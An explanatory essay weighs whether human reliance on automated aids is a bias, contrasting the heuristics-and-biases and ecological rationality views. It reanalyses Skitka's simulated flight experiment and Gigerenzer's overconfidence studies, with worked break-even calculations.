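# Is relying on automation a bias? The ecological rationality critique

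## What automation bias and ecological rationality mean

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other information, and for the errors that result. Researchers who studied cockpit automation introduced the term in the 1990s, and others have since applied it to medicine, hiring and the use of artificial intelligence generally. Critics who draw on the study of ecological rationality (the fit between a decision rule and the environment in which people use it) object to the word "bias". They argue that relying on a usually accurate machine is a good rule, even though it sometimes fails. They add that experiments with many machine errors make the rule look worse than it is.

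In one everyday case of relying on automation, Google Maps sent drivers down a dirt road on a Sunday in June 2019 to avoid a crash on Peña Boulevard, the road to Denver International Airport. Rain had turned the dirt road to mud. Some cars could not get through, and about 100 others got stuck behind them, according to CBS News' *Google Maps Mishap*. WKBW's *From detour to disaster* reports that one driver, Connie Monsees, was on her way to collect her husband and saw estimates of 47 minutes by the ordinary route and 23 by the detour. She trusted the app and took the detour. Spokane Public Radio's *Google Maps Leads About 100 Drivers Into A 'Muddy Mess' In Colorado* (2019) opens by noting that people with smartphones don't often get truly lost these days.

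Getting stuck in the mud once doesn't show whether Monsees was biased or unlucky, because any imperfect rule will sometimes produce a day like this. To judge, we would first need to know how often such detours fail. A good detour here saves 24 minutes. Suppose a bad one takes three hours longer than staying on the main road (the three hours are an assumption for illustration). Taking the detour then saves time on average as long as the share of bad ones stays below 24 / (24 + 180), or about 12%. If one detour in a thousand ends in a field, Monsees followed an excellent rule and was unlucky.

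The charge of bias requires that she passed over contrary information she could have had at the time, because the app had already given an answer. WKBW reports that the street eventually turned into a dirt road. Until then, she had little information that contradicted the app. Whether she and the others should have turned round when they reached the dirt road is a fair question, but nobody can answer it from the outcome alone. Even if they should have, one such decision is only a mistake. A bias is a mistake that people make systematically, so showing one requires running the case many times.

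### The definition and the two errors

The standard definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, reproduces their wording: people who show the bias use "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A cue is a piece of information relevant to the decision, and a heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information.

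*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, describes two kinds of error that can result. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. A nurse makes an omission error if she overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the prescribing software raised no alert. She makes a commission error if she changes a correct dose because the software recommended a different one, even though the right dose is on the chart beside her.

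The definition of a commission error covers both people who follow the aid without checking the other instruments and people who check them, see that they disagree with the aid, and follow it anyway. Skitka ran scenario studies to find out which of these happens. The difference matters to the dispute because a critic can defend not checking as a way to save effort, but that defense doesn't apply to someone who has already checked.

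It is also unclear whether "bias" refers to the habit of relying on automated cues instead of staying vigilant or to the errors that result. If it refers to the habit, a pilot who acts on a correct alert without checking it shows the bias, even though nothing went wrong. Other definitions treat the reliance as excessive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of advanced AI, describes automation bias as a tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information", and the word "overly" implies some standard for how much reliance would have been right. The survey cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and names the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of it. It adds that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable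 people are for the result.

Skitka grants that automated aids are generally accurate, and she does not treat reliance on them as bad in itself. She compares indiscriminate or inappropriate reliance on them with the inappropriate use of any other heuristic. A critic could agree with this, so the remaining dispute is about what counts as inappropriate.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to then, concluded that automation bias is partly a matter of attention, similar to the complacency that sets in when several tasks compete for an operator's attention and a machine is handling one of them. The review found automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. If the review is right about attention, some omission errors do not come from a decision rule at all, so defending the rule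 would not justify them. One could reply that looking away from a gauge that a machine monitors to check one that nobody monitors is itself a sensible rule. This reply has some force as long as the machine seldom misses anything.

### Two standards for a good judgment

Whether reliance is inappropriate depends on what one measures it against, and psychology has two traditions here.

The heuristics-and-biases approach goes back to experiments that Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and their collaborators published in the 1970s. It compares people's judgments with a law of logic or probability and calls the systematic difference a bias. Someone who thinks rain and wind tomorrow more likely than rain tomorrow has broken a law of probability, because every day with rain and wind is a day with rain; one need not wait for the weather to know it. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus*, object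 that virtually every experiment in this tradition set out to show people violating some such norm, even though its founders repeatedly said that heuristics are sometimes good and sometimes bad. (They are opponents of the programme, so their summary of it is not a neutral one.)

Researchers who take the ecological approach judge a rule by how well it serves people's goals in the environment where they use it. They draw a good deal on Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because nobody can work out how scissors cut by examining only one blade. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, develop this idea into a research programme. Its descriptive task is to catalogue the mental rules people have, and its normative task is to work out in which environments each rule succeeds or fails.

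Todd and Gigerenzer give organ donation as an example. When they wrote, 28% of Americans and 99.9% of the French were potential donors. They explain the gap by one rule that most people in both countries seem to follow, which is to stick with the default. In most American states people had to opt in to become donors, while in France they were donors unless they opted out. Another example is the recognition heuristic, by which someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players bets on that one. Predictions based on how many tennis novices recognized each player were right for 72% of the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, compared with 69% for predictions based on experts' ratings. The rule works only where the successful are also the famous, and people appear to have some sense of this, since few conclude that Chernobyl must be a large city because they have heard of it.

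That last observation matters for automated aids, because the defence of a simple rule is much stronger if people drop it when it stops fitting the environment. Todd and Gigerenzer leave open how people tell which kind of environment they are in.

Experiments on automation bias share features with both approaches. Their vocabulary comes from Kahneman and Tversky's tradition, but Skitka scored each response against what was really happening on the simulated instruments. This is a standard of success, the kind used in the ecological approach. The old dispute about whether logic is the right norm is therefore largely irrelevant here. The open questions are which situations should count towards the score and what the person could have done instead.

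### When the aid is the best cue

The ecological approach works with explicit rules, and one of the best known is take-the-best, a model of how people judge which of two options ranks higher on something they cannot observe directly. It needs a measure of how good each cue is. Cue validity is the number of times a cue pointed to the right answer, out of the times it pointed to any answer:

validity = right / (right + wrong)

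Cases in which the cue favours neither option do not enter the sum. Gigerenzer and Brighton set out the rule in three steps:

1. Search through the cues in order of validity, highest first.
2. Stop at the first cue that discriminates, meaning that it favours one option over the other.
3. Choose the option which that cue favours.

Suppose a driver has to judge which of two routes is faster. She can use a navigation app that has been right 95 times out of 100, the queue of cars she can see ahead (right 80 times out of 100) and her memory of last week's traffic (70 out of 100). She consults the app first because it has the highest validity. It discriminates between the routes by showing one as faster, so she stops searching and takes that one. She would turn to the queue or her memory only if the app showed a tie or had lost its signal. That hardly ever happens, so the app is usually the only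 cue she consults. An observer could describe her, in nearly the words of Mosier and Skitka's definition, as using an automated cue in place of seeking other information.

If the three cues err independently, a driver who looks only at the app makes 5 errors in 100, the same number as a driver who weighs all three cues perfectly. The queue and the memory both contradict the app in 8.5% of cases. The app's record then gives odds of 19 to 1 in its favour, and the other two cues together give odds of about 9 to 1 against it, so the app is still right two times in three. The driver who weighs all three cues would therefore never overrule it.

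The result changes if the other two cues are better. If each is right 90 times out of 100, both contradict the app in 5% of cases, and the app is wrong in 81% of those. Overruling the app only when both cues contradict it cuts her errors from 5 in 100 to 1.9.

| How often the other two cues are right | Errors per 100 when following the aid alone | Errors per 100 when weighing all three cues |
|---|---|---|
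| 80% and 70% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% and 90% | 5 | 1.9 |
| 100% and 70% | 5 | 0 |

In general, ignoring the other cues doesn't reduce accuracy when the leading cue outweighs all the rest combined. The loss of accuracy grows as the others approach it in quality. Todd and Gigerenzer say much the same about take-the-best, which they describe as suited to environments where cue validities differ widely and the cues convey overlapping information, and as doing badly where the cues are about equally useful. Overlap matters because checking a second instrument adds little when both rely on the same sensor.

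When a perfect cue is available, take-the-best ranks it ahead of the aid. Skitka's participants were in roughly this position, since their aid was right 94% of the time and the instructions described the other instruments as always accurate. Take-the-best therefore does not justify following the aid against those instruments, unless we also consider the effort of looking at them.

There is evidence that ignoring cues can even improve accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison over 20 data sets in which take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for multiple regression (a standard statistical method that weights every cue), and still predicted new cases more accurately. They explain such results with a formula from statistics:

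total error = bias² + variance + noise

In this formula, bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average conclusion across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its conclusions differ from sample to sample. A rule that ignores cues may have somewhat more bias but much less variance, which reduces its total error when there is little experience to learn from. This advantage isn't guaranteed, however, and in one artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, Gigerenzer and Brighton found that take-the-best did worse than a more laborious version of itself, even though its bias there was zero.

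A simple rule can do better than an elaborate one because it avoids estimating, from a few observations, how much weight each cue deserves. A new user who has seen an automated aid and the instruments disagree only twice has little to estimate from, so a simple rule may well serve her better. If she knows from the start that the instruments are always right, she has nothing to estimate and therefore no statistical reason to ignore them.

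Cue validity is a poor guide to omission errors. If a machine has a fault in 38 of 1,000 checks, and its alarm sounds 20 times, 19 of them correctly, the alarm's validity is 95%. The 19 faults it misses don't lower that figure, because validity counts only the times the alarm sounds. If the operators read silence as "all is well", silence is also a cue, and it is right in 961 of 980 cases, or 98%. Both validities are high even though the alarm misses half the faults. To judge whether relying on silence is sensible, one would have to know how common faults are and how much harm a missed one does.

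Whether it is reasonable to rely on automation can also depend on the consequences of an error. When both of the driver's weak cues contradict the app, the chance that it is wrong rises from 5% to 33%. She can still reasonably follow it, because she stands to lose perhaps twenty minutes. A pilot with the same odds who is about to shut down an engine has good reason to check again.

### Two claims in one critique

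The critics make two claims that are easy to confuse. The policy claim is that following a reliable cue is sound even though the cue sometimes fails. The measurement claim is that experiments with too many planted errors (wrong outputs or missed alerts inserted by the experimenters) give a wrong estimate of the harm from following the cue. Either claim can be true while the other is false, as a small calculation shows.

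Suppose people working without the aid are right in 85% of cases (the unaided baseline). People who always follow the aid are right exactly as often as it is, so both groups do equally well when the aid is wrong in 15% of cases (the break-even error share).

Suppose people are right 85% of the time by themselves, and an aid is wrong in 5% of real cases. People who follow the aid are right 95% of the time, a gain of ten points. In an experiment that plants errors in 30% of cases, they are right 70% of the time, a loss of fifteen points. Both of the critics' claims hold here, because following the aid is a good policy and the experiment mismeasures its effect. If the experimenters instead plant errors in 5% of cases, as in real use, the policy is still good, but the measurement claim is false because the experiment finds the same ten-point gain. Now suppose the aid is worse, wrong in 20% of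 real cases and 40% of experimental ones. The experiment finds a loss of 25 points when the true loss is 5, so the critics are right about the measurement. They would be wrong about the policy, since people do better without this aid.

The policy claim and the measurement claim need different evidence. Testing the policy claim requires knowing the error share in real use, how well people perform without the aid, and how much harm each kind of error does. The measurement claim depends on how the cases in the experiment compare with those in real use. As a remedy, critics propose representative design, which means sampling the situations in an experiment so that they occur as they do in the environment of interest.

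"Misstate" is the right word for the measurement claim because the distortion can go in either direction. Some experiments report how often people follow the aid when it is wrong, and this rate does not rise just because there are more wrong cases to count. Multiplying it by the share of cases the aid gets wrong in real use gives a reasonable estimate of the harm, provided that people behave the same way at both error rates. But participants who keep noticing the aid's errors may begin to check it, and an experiment full of planted errors would then make people look more careful than they are at work.

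Whether a policy of relying on the aid is "sound" depends on what it is compared with. A critic who points out that people do better with the aid than without it is comparing reliance with working unaided. Mosier and Skitka's definition compares reliance with vigilant information seeking, which means using the aid and also checking it. In the example with two other cues at 90%, following the aid gives 95 right answers in 100, which is more than following either of the other cues alone (90) but fewer than weighing all three (98.1). Both sides could cite the example in their favour. Deciding between them requires knowing how much time and attention the checking takes, which Mosier and Skitka's definition does not take into account.

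## How typical questions shrank the overconfidence effect

The critics' claim that an experiment with too many planted errors misstates the harm of following a cue has a precedent in research on quizzes. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists asked people which of two answers to a general-knowledge question was right, and how sure they were. People were usually surer than their results justified. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) summarises the classic finding that only about 80% of the answers people call certain are right, and about 75% of those they are 90% sure of. Warnings, rewards and clearer instructions hardly helped, so overconfidence looked like a stable bias. In 1991, three psychologists almost removed the effect by changing how they chose the questions.

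### Sampling situations as well as people

They took the idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Brunswik thought that perception and judgment adapt to the surroundings in which people use them, so experimenters should test them with situations as they occur in those surroundings. He called this representative design. He accused his colleagues of a double standard because they worried about sampling people fairly but generalised freely from a few situations they had invented.

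The usual method in psychology has long been to vary a few factors and combine every value of one with every value of the others. This makes causes easier to separate, but it removes the correlations that the factors have outside the experiment. Suppose researchers study how judges set bail by inventing cases that combine each sex with each type of offence equally often. The judges will see as many women as men on sexual charges, which does not happen in any real court.

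In a 1944 study, Brunswik had an experimenter follow a student through her daily life for four weeks, stopping her at random moments to ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. She made 180 estimates, and the experimenter measured the object each time. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote Brunswik's view that the sample might not be perfectly representative of life but was more so than any laboratory design could be.

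Few researchers have done this. Dhami and colleagues examined 143 studies of how people combine several cues into a judgment. In 42 of them, researchers who cited Brunswik or his followers made up the cases themselves. Of those 42, 33 used the every-combination design and only 3 combined the cues as they occur in reality. Sampling situations fairly is also difficult in principle, as Brunswik admitted, because researchers must first specify the population the situations come from (the reference class), and the right choice often isn't obvious.

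### City pairs at random

It is fairly obvious how to choose typical questions about city populations. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) listed all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random and paired each with every other. This gave 300 questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Solingen or Heidelberg?" They did not drop pairs for being too easy or keep them for being surprising.

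For comparison, Gigerenzer and colleagues used 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. People who write such questions tend to pick hard ones and a few misleading ones. For example, almost everyone wrongly answers New York when asked whether New York or Rome is farther north. As far as Gigerenzer and colleagues could tell, no earlier study of confidence in general knowledge had defined a population of questions and sampled from it.

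Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered both sets. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a scale from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 97 new students and a newly drawn set of 21 cities, which made 210 pairs.

| Questions | Right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, general knowledge | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 |
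| First experiment, random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |
| Second experiment, general knowledge | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 |
| Second experiment, random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 |

Overconfidence here is mean confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. In the first experiment it disappeared on the city pairs, mostly because the students got more answers right. Their accuracy was 18.8 percentage points higher than on the general-knowledge questions, while their confidence was only 4.1 points higher. Warning half the students about overconfidence did not reduce it, and neither did offering half of them a prize for the best performance.

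In the second experiment, some overconfidence probably remained on the city pairs. Of the 97 students, 60 were overconfident and 37 underconfident. If students were equally likely to be either, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in forty experiments. The overconfidence was still less than a fifth of what the same students showed on the general-knowledge questions.

### Why the same cue fails more often in a quiz

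Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the difference by how people answer when they don't know the figures. In their theory, people essentially use take-the-best, but also base their confidence on the cue, so they are as sure of the answer as the cue is valid.

One such cue is whether a city has a team in the Bundesliga, the top German football league. In pairs of large West German cities where only one had a team, that city was the bigger one 91% of the time. If a student relies on this cue and is 91% sure of each answer, she will get about 91 right out of 100 random pairs where the cue applies, so her confidence matches her accuracy.

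Now suppose a quizmaster writes 100 such questions and, to make them interesting, includes 40 in which the city with the team is the smaller one. The student gets 60 right but is still 91% sure, so she is overconfident by 31 points. If the quizmaster leaves out the exceptions, she gets every question right and is underconfident by 9 points. She uses the cue the same way both times, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of questions.

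She can't avoid this by being more careful on the tricky questions, because she can't recognise them. Her feeling of certainty may even mislead her. Koriat (2018) ran 16 experiments with two-choice questions and found that people were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones when most people got the question right, but more confident in wrong answers when most people got it wrong.

People seem to know that quizzes contain tricky questions. After each block of 50, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked the students how many they thought they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, the average estimate was only about one too low, even though the students had been overconfident about individual answers. On the city pairs, they guessed about nine too few, presumably because they expected the usual tricky questions. In the second experiment, 67 students estimated that they had got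 some of their "100% certain" answers wrong. Most explained that they were certain of each one, but knew that some would turn out wrong and couldn't tell which. That is sensible, and anyone who follows a good but fallible machine with nothing else to go on is in the same position.

### Trickiness or mere difficulty

The main weakness of the 1991 result is that the city questions were also easier. Gigerenzer and colleagues tried to address this by selecting 50 city pairs that were as hard for the students as the general-knowledge questions. Overconfidence returned, which shows that the subject matter was not responsible for the smaller effect. But the test doesn't separate trickiness from difficulty, because pairs chosen for the students' poor results are both tricky and hard.

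Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that difficulty matters most. They accept that picking surprising questions can produce spurious overconfidence, but deny that random sampling is enough to remove it. They cite two studies, by Griffin and Tversky in 1992 and by Liberman in 1996, that also drew pairs at random. The questions were slightly harder than in the 1991 study, and people were substantially overconfident, though Kahneman and Tversky don't say by how much. They add that people are overconfident about recessions, medical diagnoses and bridge tournaments, where no experimenter selects the questions. Medical diagnosis seems more relevant here than bridge, because people now use automated aids for it.

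There is also evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Gigerenzer and colleagues point to a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, who asked people both general-knowledge questions and questions about upcoming basketball games. Nobody can select games for being misleading before they are played. People answered fewer of the basketball questions correctly, yet they were less overconfident about them.

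Part of the link between difficulty and overconfidence is also arithmetic. The score is confidence minus accuracy, so it rises whenever accuracy falls more than confidence does. The confidence scale adds to the effect because it runs from 50% to 100%, so someone who is right half the time can't come out underconfident and someone who is always right can't come out overconfident. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that researchers had paid too little attention to such effects. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out the conditions mathematically and concluded that judges of all types will nearly always look more overconfident on harder questions. Finding this pattern therefore tells us little about its cause.

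A better test compares random and selected questions of equal difficulty. In the 1990s, Peter Juslin and his colleagues at Uppsala predicted and found the effect of sampling independently of the German group, and in 2000 they reviewed 130 data sets. Dhami and colleagues report that overconfidence in these data was pronounced on average where researchers had selected the questions and close to zero where they had sampled them representatively, even after controlling for difficulty. Juslin had a theory to defend, and Hoffrage co-wrote both the 1991 study and the 2004 review, but 130 data sets are a lot of evidence. An average near zero is also compatible with Kahneman and Tversky's examples, since people may be overconfident in some fields and underconfident in others.

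The 1991 theory allows for this. People who believe a cue is better than it is will be overconfident even on a random sample. The theory implies good calibration only where people have had enough experience to learn how well their cues work.

Dhami and colleagues found less consistent results outside overconfidence. In an experiment by Winman, hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after hearing an answer that one would have known it, appeared on 42% of selected questions and 29% of representative ones. In a study of bail, three cues significantly influenced judges' decisions in invented cases, but only one did in real hearings. However, general practitioners who assessed patients' mental health weighted the cues similarly in invented cases and recorded consultations. Unrepresentative cases can therefore distort a result, but researchers have to show that they do in each field.

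Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, also disputed whether overconfidence is a bias at all. He argued that it violates no law of probability, because on one respectable view probability applies to long-run frequencies and not to single answers. Kahneman and Tversky replied that most experimenters had told people to match their confidence to their accuracy. They added that a patient whose surgeon is 99% confident of a full recovery may reasonably be upset to learn that the surgeon is right only 75% of the time when she is that confident. Their reply is the more convincing, but the sampling argument, which is the one that carries over to automation, doesn't depend on Gigerenzer's philosophical argument.

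### From quiz questions to machine errors

The parts of the two cases correspond as follows.

| In the quiz | With an automated aid |
|---|---|
| A question about two cities | An event, such as a possible engine fire |
| The football cue | The aid's output |
| How often the cue is right among all city pairs | How often the aid is right in real use |
| A tricky question, where the smaller city has the team | A planted error |
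| A quiz with many tricky questions | An experiment with a high error share |

On this comparison, a participant is like the student answering the quizmaster's questions if she follows an aid that is usually right and does badly because the experimenters have made it wrong unusually often. Her score reflects their choice of events as well as her judgment.

The reference class is harder to settle for machines than for cities. A fire alarm may be correctly silent for thousands of hours and still be false half the times it sounds. An experiment on how pilots respond to the alarm should reproduce the share of alarms that are false, while one on whether they notice fires it misses should reproduce how often it stays silent during a fire. A critic who says an experiment contains too many errors has to specify which of these rates is wrong.

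The participants also differ in experience. The German students had years to learn which cities had football teams and roughly how big those cities were. Someone using a simulated aid for the first time in a laboratory knows only what the experimenters tell her and what she sees during practice. If they tell her the aid is highly reliable and then make it fail often, they have misled her, much as the quizmaster misled the student, but if they tell her the truth, her mistakes can't be excused on that ground.

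The comparison fails for many automation experiments because the student could not check her answers, while their participants had other instruments to consult. In the simulated flight task, for example, the gauges were always accurate. The student could do no better than follow her best cue, and she would have needed to know more geography to miss fewer of the exceptions. The quiz would have been comparable if Gigerenzer and colleagues had given every student a table of city populations. A student who ignored the table and relied on the football cue would still have got more questions wrong in a tricky quiz than in a typical one, but she could have got them all right by checking the table.

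## The simulated flight task that established the bias

The students in the simulated flight task did have the equivalent of such a table, because the gauges and the map on their screens were always right. Skitka describes the experiment as the first of the five studies in her NASA report, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) published it as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Half the students had an automated aid and half did the same task without one, which makes it possible to work out how much the aid's errors hurt its users' performance and how much it helped them when it was right.

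### Eighty students and a hundred events

Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, one at a time, on a PC whose screen had four parts. In the top right, they used a joystick to keep a symbol for their own aircraft lined up with a moving circle. This task was continuous and needed the most steady attention. A pink square moved from left to right across a map in the lower right. Whenever it reached a red or blue triangle, the students had to press the button of that colour, as if radioing their position. The lower left showed four gauges. If one went into a red zone, the students had to press its button, but if three did so at once, they had to press a reset button instead. If a student didn't respond within ten seconds, the gauge went back to normal and the event counted as missed.

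Students in the aided half also had an Automated Monitoring Aid in the top left, which displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid, unlike the other instruments, could miss events or give faulty information. Every student had two five-minute practice runs, with feedback after each, and then flew eight flights of just over eight minutes each. The eight flights contained 100 events in total, or one every 40 seconds on average.

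The experimenters made the aid wrong on 12 of the 100 events and right on the other 88. On six of the 12, the aid displayed nothing, so students could make an omission error. On the other six, it displayed a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, so students could make a commission error.

On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. The table shows successes instead of errors so that these results can be added to the others.

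| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events: correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 missed alerts: events noticed | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 wrong directives: not followed | 2.08 | 6 (see below) |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Despite these errors, the aided students did better overall, by five events in a hundred. Given the spread of the scores and only about 40 students in each group, the results are compatible with a true difference of between about half an event and a little over nine events in a hundred.

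Skitka remarks that the aided students performed almost exactly at the aid's level, since it was right about 88 events and they got 88.67 right on average. The match is a coincidence, because the students did not simply do whatever the aid displayed. On average, they got about five of the ordinary events wrong even though the aid was right, and made up for it by handling 5.64 of the 12 planted errors correctly. They also differed a good deal from one another. Of the 39 aided students whose commission errors Skitka reports, 18 followed at least five of the six wrong directives, and one followed none.

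### How the result was told

Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that participants without the aid "out-performed" those with it on a monitoring task. This is true of the six events that the aid did not announce, but they leave out the total score, on which the aided students did better. Aviation Today reported that students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, against 3% for those without it, and went wrong on 65% of the false prompts. These percentages match the averages in the NASA report. The magazine concluded that the difference should cause alarm about modern cockpit design, but it also left out the total score.

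Both kinds of error are now standard findings, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats them as established for aviation and task monitoring. The results on 12 of the 100 events fit that view, but someone who knew only those results would probably guess that the students were better off without the aid.

In the NASA report, Skitka also misstates the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events. She puts it at 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which makes it 59%. They followed wrong directives 65% of the time (3.92 out of six), so she probably copied the wrong number. The error makes the aided students look slightly more accurate than they were.

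### Where the break-even lies

The aid helped on ordinary events and did harm on error events, so its overall effect depends on how common the error events are. The gain on each ordinary event is the difference between the two groups' accuracy:

gain = (83.03 − 71.85) / 88 = 0.127

On the 12 error events, the aided students were right 5.64 times and the unaided students 11.82 times:

loss = (11.82 − 5.64) / 12 = 0.515

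Let *e* be the error share. At the break-even, the gains on the ordinary events cancel the losses on the error events, which means that (1 − *e*) × gain = *e* × loss. Solving for *e* gives the break-even error share:

break-even error share = gain / (gain + loss) = 0.127 / (0.127 + 0.515) = 19.8%

| Error share | Advantage of having the aid (correct responses per 100 events) |
|---|---|
| 1% | +12.1 |
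| 5% | +9.5 |
| 12% (the experiment) | +5.0 |
| 20% | −0.1 |
| 30% | −6.6 |

The aid's error rate in the experiment was well below the break-even point, so the aid was useful overall. A critic could therefore complain that Skitka planted enough errors to understate the aid's benefit, but not that she made a useful aid look harmful. If a real aid were wrong about one event in a hundred, the same students would gain about 12 correct responses per 100 events instead of five.

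The planted wrong directives did more harm than the planted missed alerts. The break-even would be 25% if the aid failed only by missing alerts, but 16% if it failed only by giving wrong directives. A designer who had to choose should therefore let these students miss an alert rather than give them a false one, at least if both mistakes are equally serious.

### How far to trust the figure of 20%

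Chance alone makes the figure rather imprecise. Allowing just for the uncertainty in the gain on ordinary events, the break-even could be anywhere from about 13% to 26%. The calculation also assumes that people would catch the same fraction of the aid's errors however often it made them. If people look at the gauges less when the aid hardly ever fails, the losses in the table are too small at the top and too large at the bottom. (Other experiments, discussed later, varied how often the aid failed.)

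The formula also assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. This is reasonable for the missed alerts in the simulation, because the experimenters took two from each of the three kinds of event that also made up the ordinary events. In a real cockpit, the aid might be right about a hundred radio calls and fail to report an engine fire. If a mistake on an error event is *k* times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event, the formula becomes gain / (gain + *k* × loss). With *k* = 10, the break-even falls from 20% to 2.4%. Even at the 12% used in the experiment, the aid stops being worth having once *k* exceeds 1.8.

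The events also have to be comparable, and Skitka's scoring complicates the comparison. The unaided students received no announcements, so to them the six unannounced events were no different from any others. Yet they scored 97% on those six and 82% on the 88 ordinary events, probably because she used two scoring rules. Any button press counted as a success on the unannounced events, because it showed that the student had noticed something, while only the right button counted on ordinary events.

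Skitka doesn't report how the unaided students scored on the six wrong directives, but their total of 83.68 only adds up if she credited them with all six. This makes sense if the aid reported a problem that didn't exist, because a student without the aid would rightly have done nothing. But she also mentions directives that told students to press the wrong button when three gauges were in the red, and an unaided student could have got that wrong too. If the unaided students had managed only their ordinary 82% on all 12 error events, the break-even would be at most about 27%. The scoring therefore probably makes the aid look somewhat worse than it was.

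The different scores also suggest that the aid helped by naming the button to press. If unaided students noticed 97% of events but responded correctly to only 82%, their main difficulty was pressing the right button in time. Students with ten minutes' practice may well need this help more than pilots would. If more practice had halved the gain on ordinary events and left everything else the same, the break-even error share would have been 11%, slightly below the experiment's own. So experts may not do better with the aid than without it, even if they are just as prone as the students to follow its errors.

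A different laboratory task gives some support for a break-even in this region. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley had people decide whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid. Aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved their performance, so an aid could still help when it was wrong 15% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley also note that in other recent studies, people with such aids fell well short of the best possible performance.

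### The case for calling it a bias

The same was true of the flight task. A student who matched the aided students on ordinary events and also caught every planted error would have scored 95. By checking the instruments, aided students could therefore have handled up to about six more events correctly, more than the five they gained from having the aid.

| How the student works | Correct responses out of 100 |
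|---|---|
| Without the aid | 83.7 |
| With the aid, as the students used it | 88.7 |
| With the aid, catching all its errors | up to 95.0 |

The best argument for the word "bias" is that the students knew they had a more reliable source than the aid. Unlike someone answering a quiz from memory, they did not have to rely on a fallible cue, because the information a vigilant student would have sought was a few inches away on the same screen. When Skitka questioned them afterwards, every aided student correctly recalled that the gauges and other instruments were accurate. Only three of the 40 said the aid was 100% reliable, and even those three estimated that it had sometimes failed.

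The students did not overrate the aid either. It was right 94% of the time both in announcing events and in giving correct directives, and on average they estimated these figures at 81% and 82%. If they meant the two kinds of failure to be counted separately, they thought the aid went wrong on about a third of events. That is well past the break-even, so by their own estimates they relied on it too much. If each figure was their impression of the aid as a whole, they thought it failed on 18 or 19% of events, which is just on the favourable side of the break-even. It is hard to know which they meant. Skitka also asked for the estimates only at the end, so some students may have noticed the errors too late to act on them.

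Some evidence suggests that students adjusted their reliance to how accurate they believed the aid was. Those who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). Skitka's summary reverses these results, giving the fewest errors to those who thought the aid most reliable. The ecological approach predicts that people will rely less on a cue they think is worse. But the correlations could also arise because students who checked the aid more often discovered more of its errors.

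*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a recent ethics article, distinguishes weak automation bias, which is failing to look at readily accessible contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, which is knowing of that evidence and following the system anyway. The article plausibly associates the weak kind with negligence. Skitka's scenario studies, discussed next, suggest that students in the flight task mostly showed the weak kind. They can still be criticized for that, but whether they were negligent depends on how much effort it would have taken to look.

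Skitka concludes that the errors are unique to automated settings and do not come from general complacency. She has good evidence for this on omission errors, because the unaided students faced the same events and hardly missed any. This part of the case for "bias" is weaker for commission errors, because the unaided students received no directives, so there is no comparison. To test whether automation caused these errors, she could have had another student call out the same wrong directives. People might have followed a human assistant just as often.

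### What checking would have cost

Skitka didn't measure how long a check took, so any estimate involves some guesswork. If a student needed two seconds to compare a directive with the gauges or the map, checking all 94 of the aid's directives would take about three of the 67 minutes of flight. This could prevent up to 3.92 commission errors, or one for every 48 seconds of checking, which seems a reasonable use of the time.

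Catching the missed alerts is more expensive, because the student has no message to tell her when to look. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds, so she would have to glance at the gauges at least that often, or 400 times over the eight flights. At one second per glance, this takes nearly seven minutes. It could prevent up to 2.44 omission errors, at a cost of 164 seconds each. (Some glances would serve both purposes, so the two costs do not simply add up.)

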